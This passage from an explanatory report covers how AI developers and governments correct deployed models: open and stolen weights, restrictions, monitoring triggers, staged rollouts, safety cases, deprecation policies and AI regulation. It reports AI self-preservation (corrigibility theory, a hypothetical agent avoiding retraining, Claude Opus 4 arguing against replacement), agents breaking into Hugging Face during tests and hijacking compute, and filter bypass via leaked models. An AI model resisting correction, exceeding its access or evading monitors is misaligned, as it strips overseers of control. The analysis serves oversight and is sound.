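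Publishing a repair can make slow installation more dangerous, because the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A device that receives updates once a year would give attackers much longer to use such attacks. This risk applies to security flaws, which a device can have in the software around its model. If a model misreads images, publishing a more accurate one doesn't make the old one easier to abuse.

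### Stolen weights

A developer can't switch off a stolen copy and may not know about the theft. If the thief keeps the weights private, the police or a cloud provider might still find and delete them. Once someone posts them online, they are effectively open weights, but without the testing a developer might have done before publishing them.

A theft can harm other developers too. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, people use one company's leaked model to devise attacks that get past the filters on another company's hosted model. The second company can't close the gaps fast enough and has to withdraw its model. It later uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences. Since little can be done after a leak, developers have to rely mostly on preventing one. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying pretraining in November 2026.

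### How far open models trail closed ones

The developer of a closed model can restrict a dangerous ability or withdraw the model. These measures protect people less once an open model has the same ability. The lag between the closed model and the open one gives others time to prepare, for instance by fixing security flaws that such a model could find. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this lag by combining many benchmarks. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test individual models.

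| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
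| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests, and they show no clear trend. AISI's cyber estimate was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then fell, while Epoch's overall figure rose slightly. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A later joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, placed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the most recent frontier models.

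On these figures, withdrawing a closed model because of a dangerous ability might protect people for several months before an open model has the same ability. This lag matters much less for ordinary faults. If a developer stops its chatbot from flattering people, its users still benefit after a rival publishes an open model that flatters.

### Delaying a release that nobody can recall

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in mid-July 2025. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out, Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", or retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes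 on 5 August (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025), about three weeks later than planned.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested for changes that it could not later prevent. Acting as attackers, its staff trained private versions of the larger model to be better at dangerous biological, chemical and cyber tasks. On most of the biology tests, they found that at least one other company's open model already scored at or near the level of OpenAI's. On one test of practical biological knowledge, the larger model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

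Comparing a model with what people can already download is a sensible way to estimate the harm its release would add. Its weakness is that every developer can make the same comparison. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, no single release seems to add much, but together they may greatly increase the capabilities available to the public.

Z.ai made a similar decision in August 2026, when it postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Epoch's Firefox attacks came later, so any controls Z.ai added did not prevent them.

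### What open weights make easier to correct

Open weights also remove an obstacle to correction, because users don't have to wait for the developer. *Deep Ignorance* quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which accepts that nobody can roll back every copy but adds that open weights let researchers around the world address a model's flaws. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, needs direct access to weights.

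Whether this leads to faster repair depends on who is using the model. Suppose 1,000 firms use a model that makes 10 wrong decisions a day at each of them. If the developer hosts the model and repairs it in 10 days, it makes 100,000 wrong decisions in that time. Now suppose the weights are open. Skilled engineers at 300 firms repair their own copies in 3 days, 600 firms install a repaired version after 60 days, and 100 never do. By day 60 the total is 9,000 + 360,000 + 60,000 = 429,000 wrong decisions, and it grows by 1,000 a day after that.

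The 300 skilled firms did better than they would have with a hosted model, but the slow firms' additional wrong decisions more than cancelled that gain. If the host had taken 60 days to repair the model, the hosted model would have made 600,000 wrong decisions and the result would have been different. With open weights, one of the skilled firms could have shared its repair without waiting for the developer. These numbers are invented, but open weights seem most valuable when the developer is slow, unwilling or out of business.

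Open weights also give users a model that nobody can change or take away, which many of GPT-4o's supporters wanted. AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, along with data privacy. A firm can avoid unannounced updates by running its own copy, but it then becomes responsible for noticing faults and installing fixes.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

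### Systems that might resist being changed

An AI system might also act to prevent its own correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. A system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone replaces that goal, so preventing the replacement serves its current goal, even if the system has no feelings or fear of being switched off. For example, if engineers plan to retrain a sales agent to grant more refunds, the agent can expect to sell less afterwards, which gives it a reason to avoid the retraining. In later experiments, some language models acted to avoid being modified or shut down, though not consistently. If such a system could copy its weights to a computer outside the developer's control, the developer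 would face much the same problem as after a theft.

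## How can developers keep a system correctable?

O'Brien and colleagues' first recommendation is that developers keep control over access to their models, but control isn't enough by itself. When a fault appears at night in a model that thousands of businesses use, the staff on duty need a way to limit the damage, permission to use it, and some idea of how using it will affect those businesses. Developers can arrange most of this in advance.

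### Five ways to restrict a model

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction a developer can place on a model already in use. A developer could use them if, for example, a coding assistant turns out to write working malware for anyone who phrases the request cleverly.

| What the developer limits | Example | Who else loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block the accounts that asked for malware | Few people, if the developer identifies the right accounts |
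| Frequency of use | Cap each account at 50 requests an hour | Heavy users |
| Capabilities | Filter out code that resembles malware | Security researchers with a legitimate need for it |
| Use cases | Stop the model from browsing the web or operating other software | Businesses whose products need those functions |
| Availability (shutdown) | Take the model off the market | Everyone |

A developer can combine these restrictions. It can also keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. It may have to shut down earlier versions too, if nobody knows whether they share the fault.

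These restrictions mostly limit the harm while engineers work on a repair.

Loosening a restriction can also create a fault. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on requests because users asked it to. Automated agents that used to stall at the limit can now run continuously, and some people use them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for all but its safety-critical customers. Testing the model alone might not have revealed this danger, because the model hadn't changed.

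### Preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery

The same framework divides the work into four stages, which it adapts from cybersecurity.

To prepare, staff work out how the model could cause serious harm, decide what evidence would trigger each restriction, and write down who may order it. A company can give this authority to many people. At Toyota, any production worker could stop the line by pulling a cord. Staff also practise the plan, including how to respond to problems nobody has predicted.

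Monitoring means testing the model regularly after release, watching its inputs and outputs, and collecting reports from users and outside researchers. Staff sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, harmless activity such as an authorised security test, and false alarms.

To carry out a correction, the developer first contains the problem, for example by disabling an account, and then repairs the underlying cause. Meanwhile, it warns the authorities and any other companies whose models may have the same fault.

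During recovery, the developer decides whether to return the model to service at all, preferably after outsiders have tested the repair. The developer also finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

Another hypothetical case shows why the preparation matters. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of requests to a model get unrelated answers because one copy of the model is hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power. The share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic rule suspends most access once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m., staff have concluded that a hack has occurred. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the head of the night team shut the model down without her.

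The automatic rule in this example could trigger too late, because people see only about a tenth of the affected answers and other software uses the rest. If the 3% refers to all answers, complaints could reach only 1.5% in the first hour, even if everyone who saw an affected answer complained. The rule would take effect only when the fault had doubled in size. Measuring complaints as a share of the answers people saw would give a much earlier warning.

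Triggers can also be too sensitive. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Staff who dismiss false alarms all day may dismiss a real one too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest acting on weak evidence when the response is mild, such as filtering an answer, and requiring strong evidence for a shutdown.

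The framework borrows established practices from other industries, but its authors did not test it at an AI company. In 2025, Reuel and colleagues still listed deployment corrections among the open problems in AI governance.

### What developers have adopted

Many developers now have at least some of this in writing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Eleven promised safeguards for models in use, and nine said when or how often they would test their models. Eight set conditions for halting a release, and seven set conditions for halting development.

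METR counted the companies' promises but did not check whether they kept them. The policies also focus on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot that flatters people could satisfy most of the policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a company can specify who decides whether to release a model. OpenAI says it won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. These roles are clear, but the leaders who make the decision are also responsible for the company's income.

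Developers have also begun to apply safety rules to models that only their own staff use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal uses because a model used internally might get around human oversight. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release.

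Some evidence suggests that releasing a system in stages helps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that a limited number of people used inside the company. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. It restored limited access after engineers had built new tests from the incidents and begun monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use. No outsider appears to have checked this, but most of the other recommendations have no evidence from a real system.

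OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were taking a test, so limiting how many employees could use a model did not protect against them.

### Running a new version silently

A developer can test an update before any user depends on it. In silent running, the old and new versions receive the same requests, but users see only the old version's answers. Engineers compare the two versions' answers and look for regressions. This works well for finding broken formats and unnecessary refusals, but the developer pays to run two models.

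Silent running can't show how people react to the new version. A flattering answer does harm by changing what the user believes or does next, but in a silent run the user never sees the answer. The user's next message also responds to the old version, so developers can't see how a conversation with the new one would develop. Agents are even harder to test this way, because engineers have to simulate the results of every email or payment that the silent version tries to send.

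### Staged release and rare harms

In a staged release, the developer gives an update to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if monitoring finds a problem. This limits how many people a bad update can reach. The chance of detecting a fault depends largely on how common it is.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot causes a certain harm in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the new version causes it in 2. The developer gives the versions to two random groups of equal size. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the new version is no worse. Each group then needs roughly this many conversations:

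*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

*p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of harm, 0.0001 and 0.0002. The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, in a one-sided test that looks only for an increase, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The test needs about 185,000 conversations per group, and the developer would expect about 19 harmful ones with the old version and 37 with the new one.

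A trial with 10,000 conversations per group would be nearly useless for this purpose. The expected number of harmful conversations is one for the old version and two for the new one, and there is about a 39% chance that the new version will show no more harm than the old one. But if the rate of harm rose from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, about 1,800 conversations per group would be enough.

The calculation assumes that monitoring catches every harmful conversation. If it catches only half, each group needs about 371,000 conversations. Engineers who check the results every day and stop at the first apparent difference will get more false alarms than the planned 5%, unless they use a test designed for repeated checks.

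How long the test takes therefore depends on the size of the service. A chatbot with 10 million conversations a day can give each version 1% of them and finish the test in two days. A hospital's chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day would need just over a year, even if it split all of them between the two versions. Small deployers can't detect rare harms alone, so they have to combine their data with other deployers' or rely on the developer.

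Some harms also appear too slowly for a short trial to detect. A two-day trial, for example, can't show whether people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over several months. And a trial of any size can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

Each stage of a rollout delays a corrective update, as testing does. If the insurer first uses its repaired system for 10% of claims, the old version still makes 180 wrong decisions a day on the rest, or 900 over five days. Short stages make sense when the old fault is serious and the developer can easily reverse the repair.

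A developer can automate that reversal, so that the old version returns as soon as errors pass a set level. This requires keeping the old version ready to run and storing records in a format both versions can read. If the new version has saved a month of claims in a different format, the rollback may fail. Staff should save the logs and note which version was running before they roll back, or they may lose the evidence for finding the cause.

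The rollback of the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, which is good evidence that a prepared developer can reverse even a very widely used update. It doesn't show that an automatic trigger would have detected the model's flattery.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure in ordinary software shows what can happen when an update is not released in stages. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. A mismatch in the data made its software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated it had affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed treatment.

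Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The update had disabled CrowdStrike's normal way of sending a repair, because many of these computers could not run long enough to receive the corrected file. Technicians had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand.

A small first stage would have been enough to catch this fault, because a crash is obvious and a large share of the computers that received the file crashed. Sending the update to 1% of those computers first would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

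CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main program. But the faulty update was one of the smaller, more frequent updates that helped the program recognise new threats, and the company sent these to everyone at once. It had reason to hurry because attackers could strike while customers waited for protection. After the outage, it said it would release these updates in stages too. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by testing new models in stages but sending every change to a chatbot's hidden instructions to all users immediately.

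### Making corrections cheaper for other people

Customers have less reason to resist a correction if they can keep working during it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with customers whose work affects people's safety. A fallback might be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

A fallback has to work when it is needed. An insurer that has dismissed everyone who knows how to assess a claim can't return the work to people, even if its contract requires it to. In some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think that limiting the use of AI from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

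Contracts can help by stating that the developer may restrict or withdraw a model for safety reasons, and that such interruptions don't count against its promise to keep the service running. They can also set refunds in advance. Generous refunds protect customers but make it more expensive for the developer to act. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, developers contact safety-critical customers first and tell ordinary subscribers by email or a public announcement.

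Exporting data helps people move to a replacement. A business needs its instructions and test cases, and a person may want years of conversations. Customers who keep these only with their provider can lose them just when they need them. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers that on 30 November it would close its services for storing reusable prompts and running tests, and advised them to move the work elsewhere.

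These recommendations are sensible, but there is little evidence about how much time they save. A researcher could measure this by comparing how quickly customers with and without a fallback accept the same correction.

### How much notice do OpenAI and Anthropic give?

Both companies publish retirement policies for the models that other businesses build into their products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
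|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly only about 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Exception for safety | Yes | None stated in the retirement policy |
| Date given before a retirement is announced | None listed | An earliest possible date, typically a year after release |
| Possible access afterwards | Dedicated capacity for some customers | Claude Opus 3 for paid subscribers and, on request, for developers; Anthropic keeps the weights of all its public models |

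OpenAI promises more notice before retiring a model, while Anthropic's earliest possible retirement dates give customers more certainty when they choose a new model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that every retirement date the company announced in 2026 was 60 to 62 days after the announcement.

OpenAI hasn't always given the six months' notice in its policy. On 14 October 2026, it told customers that it would retire versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. Its retirement list doesn't include a reason. If the reason is safety, customers would want to know what fault they will be exposed to until January. OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers even less warning, announcing the final removal of GPT-4o only 15 days beforehand.

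Six months' notice is too long if the old model has a dangerous fault. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier version of the policy, promises "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety requires a faster retirement. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud service, also reserves the right to make emergency retirements for security problems. Such exceptions let companies give long notice of ordinary replacements without delaying urgent corrections.

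Retiring old models also leaves developers with fewer versions to repair. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number. The company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This would let it restore an old model or study an old fault, but it also leaves more weights to protect from theft.

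Anthropic keeps retired models for a more unusual reason. It hopes that models will resist replacement less if retirement doesn't mean deletion. In fictional tests described in the Claude 4 system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safety, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when the test left it no ethical option. Anthropic also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. After retiring it, Anthropic kept it available to paid Claude subscribers and, on request, to developers. It is still unknown whether any of this makes a model easier to replace.

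### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them for safety-critical industries.

In a safety case for the tool that finds bleeding in head scans, the developer might claim that the tool finds 95% of bleeds in adults, that a radiologist also reads every scan, that the hospital would notice a drop in accuracy within a week, and that the developer could restore the previous version within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or a timed rehearsal of the rollback.

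Such a case can make a system easier to correct because it states what safety depends on. If the hospital stops having a radiologist read every scan, the argument no longer holds even though the software is unchanged, and staff know they must restrict the tool or find a new safeguard. They couldn't learn this from a single accuracy score.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version of the safety case for advanced AI. A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve, so a developer may have to replace its safety case even if the old one was sound.

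In September 2026, during its second halt, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

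The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review the argument and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model. Suppose a model with a hidden fault has written training examples for a second model and graded the answers of a third. Withdrawing the first model would not remove its influence on the other two. With a record of those uses, engineers would know which models to examine and which data to remove.

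By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements were slowing model releases, which suggests that they affect its decisions, but not yet that they prevent harm.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. An AI developer that writes its own safety case while hoping to resume training could make the same mistake, so the reviewers need the time, independence and technical access to look for flaws in the argument.

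## What can governments require?

Governments can speed up correction in four main ways. They can require companies to look for faults and report them, set deadlines, order repairs, or stop people using the system. American state laws mostly deal with finding and reporting faults. The European Union's AI Act also lets regulators order repairs and take systems off the market, although many of its duties don't apply yet.

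### Finding and reporting faults

Post-market monitoring is a legal duty to collect and examine evidence of how a product performs once it is in use. Article 72 of the AI Act requires this of providers of high-risk systems for as long as the systems operate. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems too, and to inform the provider if they see a risk. Suppose a college uses AI to rank applicants, and an admissions officer notices that good candidates from one region keep coming last. She would tell the provider, which could check whether other colleges have the same problem.

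A duty to report faults can reward ignorance unless companies also have a duty to look for them. Reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look may never face a deadline.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for the most widespread breaches or disruption of infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

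The provider must also investigate. Before it notifies the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule protects evidence, but a provider that waits 15 days to report might leave the fault in place for 15 days. It can avoid this delay by saving the faulty version and its logs, notifying the authorities immediately and then making the repair.

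These high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, they would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

The duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, already apply. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can help show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

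The first months of enforcement have exposed a weakness in relying on companies to report incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that AI companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked complete information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

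California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. While it was still a bill, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* described a requirement to report security incidents within 15 days. The enacted law keeps that limit for what it calls critical safety incidents, but shortens it to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. An Illinois law relies on audits, which could help uncover faults a developer has missed or would prefer not to find.

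The Medicare case shows that a reporting deadline might achieve little. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of the incident, and a 72-hour or 15-day limit would have started only then. It took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government what its agent had done, so it would have missed the 72-hour limit and may have missed the 15-day one. California's definition of an incident also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover an agent that opens private files without hurting anyone. Even if it did, a report to California wouldn't necessarily reach the Australian government.

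A deadline for reporting a fault also differs from a deadline for repairing it. In the earlier example, the insurer discovered its fault after 30 days and repaired it 10 days later. If the law gave it 15 days to report, the deadline would fall on day 45, five days after the repair. The report could still help other insurers that use the same model if the regulator warned them.

### Ordering a repair

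Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't act, Article 79 lets a national authority order it to. The authority sets the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days. That is a short time to retrain and test a model, so some providers may have to withdraw their system while they work on it. A repair that counts as a substantial modification may also need a new assessment.

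The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has used only the first of these powers so far. It sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not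 published the required summaries of their training data.

In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations: how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

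In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these agents were taking tests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. If the exemption applies, regulators will have less power over a dangerous model inside a company than over the same model after release, even though these agents had already broken into other people's computers.

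The states' penalties are much smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, $1 million is about ten minutes of sales, while a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. A small fine may still matter if the publicity damages the company's reputation, but the fine alone gives a large company little reason to withdraw a profitable model.

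### Stopping use

US federal agencies must stop using any "high-impact" AI system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The requirements include testing the system before use, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its operators, and giving people a way to appeal.

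Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the practices. They must also publish inventories of their AI systems, with some exceptions for national security and defence. These records give outsiders something to check, but agencies write them themselves, so an agency could record that it monitors a system even if nobody reads the results.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB and review it every year. The second ground could weaken the rule where it matters most. Suppose an agency has dismissed the staff who assessed disability claims and now relies on AI. Stopping the system would prevent anyone from getting a decision, so the agency's dependence on it gives the agency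 a strong legal case for a waiver to keep using it.

The memorandum also has no fines and doesn't bind private companies. But it requires the agency to show that it has the safeguards before it can keep using the system, even if nobody has proved that the system has hurt someone.

The EU has banned some uses of AI. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or use AI systems in the EU to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. Under these rules, the women whose photographs Grok edited could have done so without waiting for X to act, but only if they had found out about the images.

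Governments can also stop a model with laws written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to two of its models because of restrictions under US export controls, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* recounts. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Export controls can thus stop a hosted model quickly, but they mainly govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to requiring a particular repair.

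### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An auditor could still find faults that a company's staff missed, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company fix them.

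| Rule | Who must find the fault | Deadline | Power to order a change | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, with deployers' help | Usually 15 days to report; at most 15 working days to obey a correction order | National authorities can order repair, withdrawal or recall | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | Begins December 2027 or August 2028 |
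| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Provider; the Commission can also evaluate | Report without undue delay | Commission can require repair, restriction or recall | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force; only information requests used |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Agency | Practices due by April 2026 | Agency must stop non-compliant use | No fine | In force, with waivers |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No specific repair order | $1 million per violation | In force |
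| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | No specific repair order | $1 million, then $3 million | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor | None enforceable | None | None | Signed; voluntary |

### Outside testers and embedded evaluators

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail:

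- Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.
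- A powerful new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures.

Embedded evaluators would work somewhat like bank supervisors. An ordinary tester examines a model at one moment, usually with whatever access the company allows. An embedded evaluator could also see incidents that never became public, read staff warnings, and check whether engineers finished promised repairs. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have learned that testers were uneasy about the April 2025 GPT-4o update before its release.

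To have any effect, the evaluator would need to report its findings to someone. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Other agencies could not suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

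The draft would allow suspension only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of the recently disclosed incidents caused that much harm, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A chatbot that overlooked suicidal teenagers would not qualify, however many were harmed, because the harm would not come from any of those three sources.

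A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government broader authority to halt dangerous models and write detailed rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker on both. In comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also raises the fair concern that a president might use shutdown powers against a company he dislikes. Requiring a judge's approval makes such abuse harder but could slow the response to an emergency.

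### The waiting period

Amodei proposes a waiting period for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable AI models. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model in this work for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Both this proposal and Anthropic's 14-day trial exempt safety work.

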